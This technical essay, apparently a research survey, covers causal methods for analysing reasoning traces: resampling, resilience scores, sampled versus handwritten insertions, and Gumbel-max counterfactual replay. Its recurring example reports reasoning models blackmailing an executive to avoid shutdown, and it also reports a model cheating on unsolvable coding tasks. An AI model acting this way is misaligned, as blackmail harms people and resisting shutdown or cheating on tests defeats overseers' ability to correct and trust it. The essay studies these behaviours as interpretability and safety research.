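Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80% of continuations that contain a certain plan and in 40% of those where the plan never appears. A researcher replaces the plan with a different sentence, but the model restates the plan later in three quarters of the continuations. If the restated plan has its full effect, the model still blackmails in 70% of them, so the measured drop is 10 percentage points instead of 40. The KL divergence shrinks even more, from 0.38 to 0.03, because for small differences it is roughly proportional to the square of the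 difference.

Removed ideas come back because the text before the cut still leads to them. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), for example, took solutions to competition mathematics problems, kept the first 75% of each, and regenerated the rest. The new text often recovered the same core reasoning when the original solution was correct, and typically continued along a similar wrong line when it was flawed.

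A researcher can use the smaller effect to judge whether the model needed to write the sentence at that particular point. But testing whether the idea mattered requires keeping it out of everything that follows.

### Resampling until the content stays out

Macar and colleagues measure how hard this is with a resilience score. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
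2. Compare every sentence of the continuation with the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and find the closest match.
3. If the match is above a threshold, add one to the score, cut the trace just before the match and let the model continue from there.
4. Stop when no sentence in the new continuation is above the threshold, or after a preset maximum number of rounds.

The threshold is the median similarity. If the target is sentence 20 and the model restates it at sentence 26, the next cut comes just before sentence 26. If the model restates it again at sentence 41, but not after a third cut just before sentence 41, the score is 2. Macar and colleagues also describe resilience as the number of interventions needed before the content stays absent. That number would be 3 here because it includes the final, successful intervention.

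The score also depends on how much text follows the target. If each of 100 later sentences had a 1% chance of passing the threshold by accident, 63% of continuations would contain a false match. A sentence whose content never returned would still survive about one round on average. Sentences near the end of a trace have fewer chances to match, which makes it hard to compare types of sentence that tend to occur in different places.

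### Importance after complete removal

Macar and colleagues use the same idea to revise counterfactual importance. They call the result counterfactual++ importance:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\big\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

The symbols mean the same as before, but the condition now requires that neither the new sentence at position $i$ nor any sentence after it resembles the original sentence $S_i$.

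The condition doesn't apply to sentences before position $i$, although Macar and colleagues describe the content as absent from the entire trace. If the model has already written "My primary goal is survival" at sentence 10, removing a similar line at sentence 30 leaves the earlier one in the prefix. A related statement in different words, such as one about preventing the shutdown at all costs, may also remain because it falls below the similarity threshold.

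### The blackmail experiment

The main test uses a scenario devised by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An AI agent with access to a company's e-mail learns that an executive plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In the version Macar and colleagues used, the agent has seven minutes left, and only this executive can stop the shutdown.

They tested four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the larger Qwen3-235B, Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

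Counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across sentence types, so it was little help in identifying which ones drove the blackmail. We would expect this if the models often restated the influential ideas, but a very noisy measure could also produce this result.

The revised measures separated the sentence types more clearly. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, surviving about 1 to 4 rounds, and their importance after complete removal was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had a larger effect. In slides about the work, Macar and colleagues report that planning sentences and sentences identifying leverage scored higher on both measures.

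"Low" resilience is relative here. If the chance of a match were the same in every round, an average of one round would mean that the content returned in half of the continuations, and an average of four would mean that it returned in 80%. Some of these returns may be false matches.

The importance figures are very small. If the model blackmailed in half of the continuations with the sentence, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would mean a change of only 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate. The labelling rules also make the result more convincing. They count a plan that emphasises survival as self-preservation instead of planning, which, if anything, should have raised the importance of the self-preservation sentences.

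However, the figures are below about 0.01, the level that sampling error alone would normally produce when two outcomes are common. Discarding continuations raises that level further. The scores could be this low if the researchers pooled continuations before calculating the divergence, or if nearly all continuations from a given point ended the same way. The second explanation is plausible for later sentences, since every original trace ended in blackmail. Part of the result would then show only that the outcome was already nearly certain when the model wrote about survival.

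### Rejecting the content or discarding continuations

To obtain continuations without a given idea, a researcher can either reject the idea each time it appears and have the model continue from that point, or sample complete continuations and discard those that contain it. These methods can give very different answers.

Suppose half of 1,000 continuations end in blackmail, and a sentence about survival has no effect on the decision. The model writes the sentence mainly to justify blackmail it has already decided on, so the sentence reappears in 80% of the continuations that end in blackmail and 20% of the others.

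| Outcome | Sentence reappears | Sentence stays out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No blackmail | 100 | 400 | 500 |

If a researcher keeps only the continuations without the sentence, 500 remain, and 100 of them end in blackmail. The blackmail rate appears to fall from 50% to 20%, with a KL divergence of 0.19, even though the sentence has no effect. That divergence would be more than 60 times the highest figure reported for self-preservation.

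In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn social scientists who run experiments on people against dropping observations based on anything the treatment could have affected. In a trace, the treatment is the replacement of the sentence, which can affect whether the idea returns later, so dropping traces based on whether it returns is the same mistake. The filter in counterfactual importance avoids the problem because it checks only the replacement itself, before any later text exists.

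Rejecting the sentence gives the correct answer in this example. The researcher cuts the trace where the sentence reappears, but the text before the cut already contains the decision. The model therefore justifies the blackmail another way, and the blackmail rate stays at 50%.

The difference can be written exactly. Let $r_j$ be the probability that the model restates the idea at position $j$, given the text so far. For a continuation $T$ that never contains the idea,

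$$p_{\text{discard}}(T) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{reject}}(T) \prod_{j \ge i} (1 - r_j),$$

where $p_{\text{discard}}$ and $p_{\text{reject}}$ are its probabilities under the two methods, and $Z$ makes the probabilities on the left add up to 1. The product is the chance of getting through the whole continuation without restating the idea. Discarding therefore favours continuations in which the model was unlikely to mention the idea anyway.

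In the example, the product is 0.2 for continuations with blackmail and 0.8 for the others. Dividing each count by its product removes the bias, because the 100 continuations with blackmail and the 400 without it then count as 500 each. But in a real trace, the researcher would have to estimate the chance of a restatement at every position, which would take many more samples.

### The side effects of rejection

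Rejection also has a drawback, because it changes how the model samples. If the model restates a plan 95% of the time at some point, the researcher redraws until one of the other 5% comes up. Without rejection, a continuation would avoid the plan at six such points only about once in 64 million attempts. The model wrote every sentence, but the complete trace shows how it behaves when an idea is forbidden, which may differ from how it behaves when it happens not to generate that idea.

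Repeated rejection can also select for paraphrases that the similarity check misses. A model that keeps writing a plan to blackmail an executive may eventually call it "a frank private conversation". The procedure would then record the plan as removed, and because the model still blackmails the executive, the plan would look unimportant.

The cut may also come too late. If the model writes twenty sentences that build up to a plan before restating it, cutting the restatement leaves those sentences in the prefix, and they may lead to the same action without an explicit plan.

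### Which of these the published method does

*Thought Branches* computes the resilience score by rejection, as the procedure in its appendix shows. That procedure returns only the number of rounds, but the formula for importance after complete removal describes the outcomes of continuations that never contain the removed content, so the importance measure, as defined, selects continuations by their later text.

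Macar and colleagues say they use the resilience analysis to identify these continuations. This could reduce the bias, because the researchers would have nothing to discard if they continued every trace until the content was gone and used all the resulting outcomes.

Some selection would probably remain, for two reasons. First, a trace that reaches the maximum number of rounds still contains the content, so the formula excludes it. Second, the procedure cuts at the closest match instead of the first one. If the model restates an idea loosely at sentence 26 and almost word for word at sentence 41, the cut comes before sentence 41. The looser version stays in the prefix, and if it is above the threshold, the formula excludes the finished trace too.

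Selection is a bigger concern for planning than for self-preservation. A model that blackmails someone has usually written a plan to do so, so discarding every continuation with such a plan removes most of the blackmail almost by definition. The high importance of planning sentences could therefore come partly from the filter. Plans probably still matter, because planning sentences also got high resampling scores in the mathematics problems that Bogdan and colleagues studied, without any filter on later text. But the size of the effect in the blackmail scenario is uncertain.

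For self-preservation sentences, selection could produce a score near zero only by cancelling out a real effect, and it would have to do so in all four models. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, which had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. That test avoids the selection problem because it doesn't discard continuations based on their later content. But the prompt already mentions the shutdown, so one more sentence about survival may add little.

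A cleaner removal test would cut at the first match each time, continue every trace to its end, and report all the outcomes, including those for traces where the content could not be removed. It would also need a control for the extra resampling. The researcher could cut other traces at similar points the same number of times without rejecting any content, as in the placebo runs used for agents. The difference between the two groups would show the effect of rejecting the content.

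### Stated motives and internal ones

In the abstract they presented at the ICLR conference, Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". This claim concerns the sentences rather than the model's motives. In the paper's discussion, the researchers call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is occurring in current models, since their method examines only text and a model's internal representations may not match what it writes.

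They still consider the result suggestive. A model often has to write out its goals and conclusions to reason through a complicated situation, so a goal that matters should tend to appear in the trace and have an effect there. This argument is weaker for a goal the model can infer directly from the prompt. The e-mails make the threat of shutdown obvious, so the model may respond to it without writing anything about survival.

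Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in similar scenarios. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern in that version raised the rate, while strengthening a pattern associated with calm lowered it.

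In separate coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, strengthening the desperation pattern also made it cheat more often. In some cases its reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no visible sign of desperation, so a researcher would have had no desperate sentence to remove from the trace. However, desperation isn't the same as self-preservation, and this model wasn't one of the four in the resampling experiment.

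## Do replacements sampled from the model work better than handwritten ones?

Sometimes a researcher wants to add an idea to a trace instead of removing one, for example to find out whether a moment of doubt would have stopped a model from blackmailing someone. The researcher could write a doubtful sentence and insert it, or sample from the model until it produces one.

Macar and colleagues favour sampling, which works as follows:

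1. Cut the trace at the chosen point and sample many candidates for the next sentence, all from the same prefix.
2. Keep the candidates that express the chosen meaning, such as doubt.
3. Let the model continue from each one to an answer, and compare the outcomes with those of ordinary continuations from the same cut.

Sampling a candidate takes little compute because each is only one sentence, or about 29 tokens in the mathematical traces described earlier. If the model expresses doubt 1% of the time, collecting 50 doubtful candidates takes about 5,000 samples, or 145,000 tokens. That is less than the 210,000 tokens needed for 100 continuations from the middle of such a trace.

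The filter should look only at the new sentence, because selecting traces by their later text would bias the result.

There is a limit to how far a common meaning can move the outcome. If $q$ is the probability that the next sentence has the chosen meaning $M$, then the rate of outcome $A$ among ordinary continuations is

$$P(A \mid h) = q\,P(A \mid h, M) + (1-q)\,P(A \mid h, \text{not } M).$$

If a behaviour is common, any kind of sentence that eliminates it must be uncommon in ordinary continuations. Suppose 80% of ordinary continuations end in blackmail, but none do when the next sentence expresses doubt. Sentences expressing doubt can then make up at most 20% of next sentences, because otherwise the overall rate would be below 80%.

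### Four sources of sentences

Macar and colleagues compared sampled sentences with three kinds of off-policy text: handwritten sentences, sentences from a different model, and sentences the same model had written in another context. They used the blackmail scenario and a second scenario about whistleblowing. The sentences fell into six categories, including doubt, ethical reflection and considering a different approach.

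In both scenarios, the effects of off-policy insertions clustered near zero. Sampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets. In the blackmail scenario, the pattern was similar at causally important positions and at random ones. But sampling a sentence from the model doesn't guarantee a large effect, since sampled sentences about self-preservation barely changed the blackmail rate.

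The 100% figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect. It could also partly reflect noise if the filter left few candidates at some positions. With a true blackmail rate of 50%, five continuations would all avoid blackmail about 3% of the time, and a study with many positions would include some such cases by chance. The consistent direction of the effects is better evidence, because noise alone would raise the rate about as often as it lowered it.

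### What happened immediately after the insertion

The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table includes the results for problems from the MATH dataset. The acknowledgement figures for blackmail are 100% minus the other two columns.

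| Task | Source of the sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.2% | 67.4% |
| Blackmail | The three off-policy sources | 24.5–27.6% | about 8–14% | 62.0–64.7% |
| Mathematics | Sampled at that point | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Different model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
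| Mathematics | Same model, other context | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored sampled sentences less than half as often as they ignored the others. However, most of that difference came from the models acknowledging sampled sentences more often, and they changed their plans only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. This small increase is surprising given how much the final outcomes differed.

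One explanation is that plans changed after off-policy insertions but later changed back, and a window of 128 characters is too short to show the reversal. Another is that the changes went in different directions and cancelled out. In one published example, the inserted sentence is a handwritten question about whether the approach is right, and the model then moves from a technical plan towards exploiting the executive's affair. In another, the inserted sentence comes from the same model's other traces, and the model then moves from exploiting personal issues to looking for a technical solution. Both count as plan changes, although they probably have opposite effects on blackmail.

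The categories also include changes that would have happened anyway, because a model often moves to a new idea within a sentence or two. Two of the published examples continue from the same prefix and the same sampled sentence, "However, that's speculative." In one, the model turns to another e-mail without addressing the doubt, and in the other it considers writing to the board. The researchers had no comparison group without an insertion, so they can't tell how many plan changes the inserted sentences caused.

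In mathematics, the models ignored sampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than changes of strategy. For instance, "Let me consider a different approach" makes sense in almost any algebra problem, while a strategic objection needs to fit the situation.

The mathematics results also include an average effect score from 0 to 5, based on how similar the text before and after the insertion is. Sampled sentences scored highest, at 3.84, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others, although handwritten sentences did better on the categories. The standard error for sampled sentences was about three times as large, so if the scores varied equally, their average came from roughly a ninth as many examples. Neither measure shows whether the answer changed. Von Recum and colleagues found that models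 usually recover from a disrupted step in mathematics, so even a real change of plan may not affect the answer.

### "Not me" or "not relevant"

In their slides, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy text triggers error correction, and that the model ignores or overwrites it as "not me" or "not relevant". These are different explanations, since "not me" means the model reacts to text in an unfamiliar style and "not relevant" means the text doesn't fit the reasoning around it.

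Sentences that the same model wrote in another context help to separate these explanations. They have the right style but the wrong context, so they should work better than another model's sentences if style is what matters. In mathematics, the two sources gave almost the same results in every column of the table. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored all three off-policy sources at similar rates. These results favour the second explanation and fit Napa and colleagues' finding that models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces.

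An experiment on whole passages gives similar results. Von Recum and colleagues modified traces 30% of the way through and then had a different model continue some of them. QwQ-32B usually reached the correct answer for 99.3% of problems when it continued its own traces, and for 97.1% when it continued those of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the small model, the figures were 65.3% with its own traces and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's. The ability of the model that continued the trace mattered far more than which model wrote the beginning. But the borrowed passage here addressed the same problem, so it was probably relevant.

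*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests the opposite combination, familiar style with irrelevant content. The researchers cut a trace, insert the start of the same model's reasoning about a different question, and let the model continue. They use only questions the model can already answer correctly. If the model follows the inserted reasoning, it will answer the wrong question.

### When predetermined text had the larger effect

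A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong got a different result. It compared methods for steering models during their reasoning in five settings, including a blackmail scenario with a version of DeepSeek-R1. In most settings, inserting predetermined text at random positions changed behaviour more than resampling did. Resampling had little effect even when the researchers allowed more interventions per trace. They suggest that a model already heading towards a behaviour usually expresses it in another way.

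This shows that models do not always ignore off-policy text. Von Recum and colleagues found another exception when they appended the word "Wait" after their modifications to traces on logic problems. When they had replaced an early step with reasoning about an unrelated topic, adding the word increased the share of problems on which most continuations were correct, with an average gain of 20.5 percentage points across models. After an early wrong step, the gain was only 0.9 points. Although the researchers chose the word in advance, it may still have been on-policy, since models often write "Wait" themselves after such disruptions and could plausibly have written it here.

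The LessWrong result doesn't contradict the narrower finding about sampled sentences, because the two studies used resampling differently. The LessWrong study rejected text that matched certain patterns and accepted whatever the model wrote instead, while Macar and colleagues selected sentences with a particular meaning.

Suppose that 60% of the next sentences state a harmful plan in words that a filter detects, 30% state it in other words, and 10% express doubt. The model carries out the plan in 80% of continuations after either wording and in 20% after doubt. The overall rate is

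$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

If a researcher rejects sampled sentences that contain the detected wording, three quarters of the remaining sentences still state the plan, and the rate falls only to 65%. If the researcher instead keeps only sentences that express doubt, the rate falls to 20%. In both cases, the model generates all of the sentences from the same point in the trace.

The number of insertions also differed. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of one sentence, but the LessWrong study could insert text repeatedly throughout a trace. If each insertion independently had a 10% chance of changing the outcome, ten insertions would change it in about 65% of traces. The effect of a single insertion would be hard to distinguish from noise with 100 continuations per group.

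The two studies also had different aims, which affects what counts as success. Someone trying to prevent harmful behaviour can use any text that works, including direct arguments for a better course of action. The result shows how the model responds to that text, even though the model might never have written anything like it. Explaining why a model behaves as it does requires measuring the effect of sentences that actually occur in its reasoning. Those sentences may really have a weak effect, even if a stronger intervention exists.

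Neither study directly tested whether sampled sentences have more influence than handwritten ones with the same content. To test that, researchers would need to compare the effects of inserting a sampled sentence and a handwritten one at the same positions in the same traces, and check that both sentences made the same claim.

### Sentences in the same category can mean different things

The published examples from the comparison by Macar and colleagues suggest that the handwritten and sampled sentences often differed in content. In the consequences category, the handwritten example is a question about the potential consequences of an action, while the sampled one is about whether an e-mail requires any action. In the pausing category, the handwritten example is "Wait, let me think about this more carefully", while the sampled one is "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess."

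The sampled sentence in the second pair proposes something the agent could do instead of blackmail. That concrete alternative might make it change the outcome more, whether the sentence was sampled or handwritten. A few examples can't show how common this was, but some of the advantage of sampled sentences could come from being more specific.

A similarity filter might not catch such differences, because "But is that ethical?" and "But is that feasible?" are different objections in nearly the same words. Even identical words can mean different things in different places. "I'm not sure" could express doubt about whether to threaten the executive, or about whether the threat would work. For a stricter check, a person or another model could identify the objection in each sentence, given the text before it, without being told the sentence's source.

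### Separating a meaning from its wording

All the candidates follow the same prefix, so any difference in outcomes beyond sampling error comes from the candidates themselves. But they can differ in length, tone and other content as well as in the chosen meaning, and any of these could have caused the difference.

Rare candidates are particularly likely to differ in ways other than the one being tested. Suppose that, at some point in a blackmail trace, a model almost never considers ethics unless it has also thought of contacting the board. Nearly every candidate that passes an ethics filter would then mention the board too. The experiment would correctly measure the effect of those sentences, but it couldn't show that the ethical concern caused it.

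*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with edits to prompts. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while merely paraphrasing part of the question changed it 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is poor evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

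Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. After making this comparison, they still found a clear gender bias when they asked models to identify people's occupations from short biographies.

They didn't test reasoning traces, but a similar control would be easy to add. To study doubt, a researcher could keep a second group of sampled sentences that are about as long and mention the same plan but express no doubt. If both groups changed the outcome equally compared with ordinary continuations, doubt would not explain the change. In the ethics example, the second group would need to mention the board without raising any ethical concern. The model may seldom write such sentences, so this control could require many more samples.

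### Meanings the model never produces

Choosing replacements from the model's samples can't test an idea that none of the samples express. If the idea is missing from 5,000 samples, the model probably produces it less than 0.06% of the time, and searching further soon takes a lot of compute. Raising the temperature may produce the idea more often, but the result would no longer describe the model under its original settings.

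Sampled replacements may miss important ideas. A model that never considers the harm to its victim might behave very differently if it did, but a researcher can't learn this from sentences the model generates at that point. Inserting a handwritten sentence can test the idea, although the measured effect will include the model's reaction to text it would not have written there.

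## Can the same random draws be replayed after a change?

After a replacement step, the model uses random draws to generate the rest of the trace. If those draws are new, the continuation can differ from the original run by chance alone. Replaying the original draws avoids this.

Reusing the draws also changes the question from one about an intervention to one about a counterfactual. In Pearl's distinction, an intervention shows what happens in general after a change, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case. The rates at which a model solves a problem with and without a certain plan describe an intervention, but those rates can't establish whether one successful trace that contained the plan would have failed without it. That requires an assumption about how the random draws in that run would have carried over.

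### Gumbel-max sampling

To reuse the draws, a researcher needs a sampler that keeps the randomness separate from the model's probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, both chose the Gumbel-max method. At each position, the sampler gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary its own random number $g_i$, and emits the token with the highest total:

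$$x = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i).$$

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can produce as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1. With this noise, the sampler chooses each token with exactly its probability $p_i$, so the method produces the same distribution of text as ordinary sampling. After an edit, the model computes new probabilities and the sampler adds the old noise to their logarithms.

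Suppose the next token is "So", "Wait" or "Now", and an edit earlier in the trace makes "So" more likely.

| Token | Noise | Original probability | Original total | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Now | 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.05 | −2.90 |

In the original run, "So" is twice as likely as "Wait", but the model samples "Wait" because the random number for "Wait" is large. After the edit, the same random number is no longer large enough, and the model samples "So".

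Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate this noise when they need it, which avoids storing one number per vocabulary token at every position. Restarting the generator from its original seed wouldn't work because the new run begins partway through the text, so the draws would line up with the wrong tokens.

Gumbel-max sampling also has a property called counterfactual stability. The replay can switch from the original token to another one only if the edit multiplied the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. In the example, the edit halved the probabilities of "Wait" and "Now" and raised that of "So" by a third, so the replay can switch from "Wait" to "So" but not to "Now".

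Chatzi and colleagues warn that top-p sampling can break this guarantee. A token that top-p excluded from the original run may have a very large random number. If the edit brings that token into the permitted set, it can be sampled even though its probability has barely changed. Bogdan and colleagues used top-p sampling for their mathematical traces, so the guarantee wouldn't apply if those traces were replayed.

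### Recovering noise for existing text

Researchers often have a trace without the random draws that produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to recover suitable noise from the text and the model's probabilities. At each position, the procedure has three stages:

1. Draw the winning total from a standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the token that appears in the text.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, allowing only values below the winning total.
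3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves its noise.

If the totals for "Wait" and "So" are 0.30 and −0.31, the subtraction gives noise values of 1.5 and 0.2. But many other values would also have made "Wait" win, so the procedure finds noise that could have produced the text but may not be the noise that did. Across all the noise that could have produced "Wait" in this example, a replay keeps "Wait" half the time and switches to "So" the other half. Without the original draws, we may therefore only be able to give a probability for what would have happened.

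*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses recovered noise to revise students' writing. The method finds noise that would have led a language model to produce a student's text, changes the prompt to ask for a different score, and replays the noise so that the revision stays close to the original. Teachers considered these revisions more similar to the students' work than revisions from other methods.

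Multiplying the noise by an adjustable factor can also control the similarity. Scaling ordinary Gumbel noise has the same effect as changing the temperature, so with any factor other than 1, the result no longer shows what the original sampler would have done.

Replaying the Gumbel noise preserved much of the students' writing, even though they did not choose their words by drawing such noise. So similarity to the original text is poor evidence that a noise model describes how the text was produced.

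### Why data cannot confirm the noise model

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its continuations, whether or not they include a plan. The plan may make no difference to any run, or it may make every run that would have failed succeed and every run that would have succeeded fail. The success rates are the same in both cases, and sampling more continuations won't distinguish them, because each run shows the outcome either with the plan or without it, never both.

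The same problem arises with tokens. The common sampler described earlier lays the probabilities end to end on a line and picks one point on it. Suppose the order is "So", "Wait", "Now" and the draw is 0.92. The original probabilities give "Now" and the new ones give "Wait", although the edit halved the probabilities of both tokens. If the order is "Wait", "So", "Now", the same draw still gives "Now" before the edit but gives "So" after it. Both orders produce every token at the right rate, so we can't tell which replay is correct from any amount of sampled text.

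Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise partly because it doesn't depend on this arbitrary order. They also appeal to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the highest total wins. If there are more than two options and the noise has the same distribution for each, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. This is a reason to choose Gumbel noise if we accept Thurstone's model, but it isn't evidence for the model.

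Counterfactual stability doesn't determine which noise model to use either, because other models also have it. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

A researcher who knows which sampler produced a trace can avoid this choice by replaying that sampler. This shows what the software would have printed after the change, but the answer may depend on how its developers happened to number the vocabulary. Someone who wants to know whether a step mattered to the model's reasoning probably doesn't want the answer to depend on that numbering.

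### Replays of edited text

In their best-known example, Chatzi and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who searches for an enchanted island and ends up with nothing. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. The story diverged from the original after a few words when the model used new random draws. When they replayed the original draws, the next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way, but the plot then changed and Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

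Other small edits had different effects with the same random draws. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story, while replacing "sea" with "blue" led to another happy reunion. These results show that the name was enough to change the ending in this run, with this noise, but not that captains called Maeve generally get happier endings.

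The researchers also tested 2,000 questions from real users on two models, replacing one randomly chosen token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. The text after the replacement stayed closer to the original when the model reused the original draws than when it used new ones. This held at different temperatures and with top-p sampling, despite the missing guarantee. The result confirms that the replay works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the counterfactuals are correct, because the method favours the original tokens by design.

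Their final experiment used replay to look for bias. The Llama model generated records for 114 fictional people, in which men and women had the same median income. The researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The same pattern appeared when the researchers held fixed the attributes between sex and income, such as occupation, but the changes varied less.

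Replay helped here because it compared each record with an altered version of itself, whereas comparing medians meant comparing different people. Sampling new continuations of both versions would show the same average effect, but it would take more samples.

### Replays with an edited model

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. In one case, they used MEMIT to adjust some of the model's weights, changing the stored location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They then recovered the random draws behind text from the original model and reused them to generate text with the edited model.

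They first tested this on 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, where a precise edit should have changed almost nothing. Of the techniques they tried, MEMIT changed the text least, but the edit distance was still 10% to 15%, which roughly means that a tenth or more of the text was different.

For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the replays placed it in Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. One sentence had said that Bernard le Gendre established the museum in 1308, and its replay said that Pope Hadrian established it in 1108.

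The researchers treat such changes as side effects of the edit or as signs of associations the model had learned between places and other facts. But they note that slight differences in token choice accumulate quickly. If a small change in probability flips one token, everything after it may differ. The amount of changed text is therefore a poor measure of how much an edit changed the model's knowledge, and would be an equally poor measure of a reasoning step's importance.

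### Shared draws on the four-step chain

Mahale uses the original random draws to define a total effect for a single run. The researcher resamples one step with new randomness, recomputes the later steps using their original draws, and subtracts the original outcome from the average new outcome.

In the original run, the retrieval, the tool call and the outcome were all 1. The tool call copied the retrieval because its random number was 0.770. Reusing that number makes the tool call copy whatever the retrieval returns. When the retrieval is redrawn, it is 0 half of the time, which makes the tool call and the outcome 0 as well. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the effect is −0.50.

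| Step | Role | Total effect with shared draws | Direct effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When the later draws stay the same, the filler steps score exactly zero because no later step depends on them. With new draws, they scored the same as the steps that mattered.

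This result depends on the filler having no effect on the tool call. In a reasoning trace, even an empty remark is part of the model's input and may slightly change the probabilities of every later token. Changing the captain's name altered the story's ending, even though the name seemed irrelevant to the plot. A filler sentence in a real trace could therefore get a nonzero score.

### When a step's influences cancel out

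The retrieval can also score zero. In one run in ten, the tool call's random number is 0.9 or higher, so the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval is 1, so the tool call is 0 and the outcome, which is their average, is 0.5. If the researcher changes the retrieval to 0 and reuses the random number, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5.

The total effect of the retrieval in this run is exactly zero, the same as for a filler step. Its direct effect is −0.25, because the outcome falls when the tool call can't respond. Sampling more continuations wouldn't change this, because the zero comes from two real influences that cancel out, not from noise. The effect is also zero with new draws in these runs.

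The zero correctly indicates that, under this noise model, a different retrieval would not have changed the outcome. It doesn't show that the retrieval did nothing. In Mahale's example, a retrieved document supports approving an application but also prompts a later check to raise a flag. The document influences the decision in two ways, even if the decision would have been the same without it.

The influences cancel exactly only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the outcome. When Mahale tried five other weights, the exact zeros disappeared, but the total effect can still be misleading. With weights of 0.4 for the retrieval and 0.6 for the tool call, the same kind of run would give a total effect of +0.10 even though the step's direct effect was −0.20, which has the opposite sign.

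### Why the difference is not a share

In the original run, the total effect of the retrieval was −0.50 and its direct effect was −0.25. It doesn't follow that half of its influence passed through the tool call, because a share calculated this way can exceed 100%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before discovering the problem.

To see how, change the outcome to

$$y = 0.2\,a_1 - 0.8\,a_3,$$

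so that the retrieval raises it directly but lowers it through the tool call. In the run where both are 1, the outcome is −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval with the original random number gives −0.6 half the time and 0 the other half, so the total effect is +0.30. Keeping the tool call at 1 gives an average outcome of −0.7 and a direct effect of −0.10. The difference between the effects is 0.40, which is 4/3 of the total.

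A share of 133% makes no sense, and it would rank this step above one that acts entirely through later steps, which has a share of 100%. Statisticians have known about the problem since at least the 1990s. Mahale now calculates a share only if the direct and total effects have the same sign, the direct effect is no larger than the total, and the total is not close to zero.

A ratio that passes these checks can still mislead if the outcome requires two steps together. Suppose the outcome is 1 only when both the retrieval and the tool call are 1, and the tool call always copies the retrieval. In a run where both are 1, redrawing the retrieval gives a total effect of −0.50. The direct effect is also −0.50, because a retrieval of 0 makes the outcome 0 even if the tool call stays at 1. The difference is zero, which suggests that no effect passes through the tool call. But if the researcher kept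 the retrieval at 1 and let only the tool call respond to the redraw, the average outcome would also fall by 0.50. Reporting the total and direct effects separately is safer.

### What happens once the texts diverge

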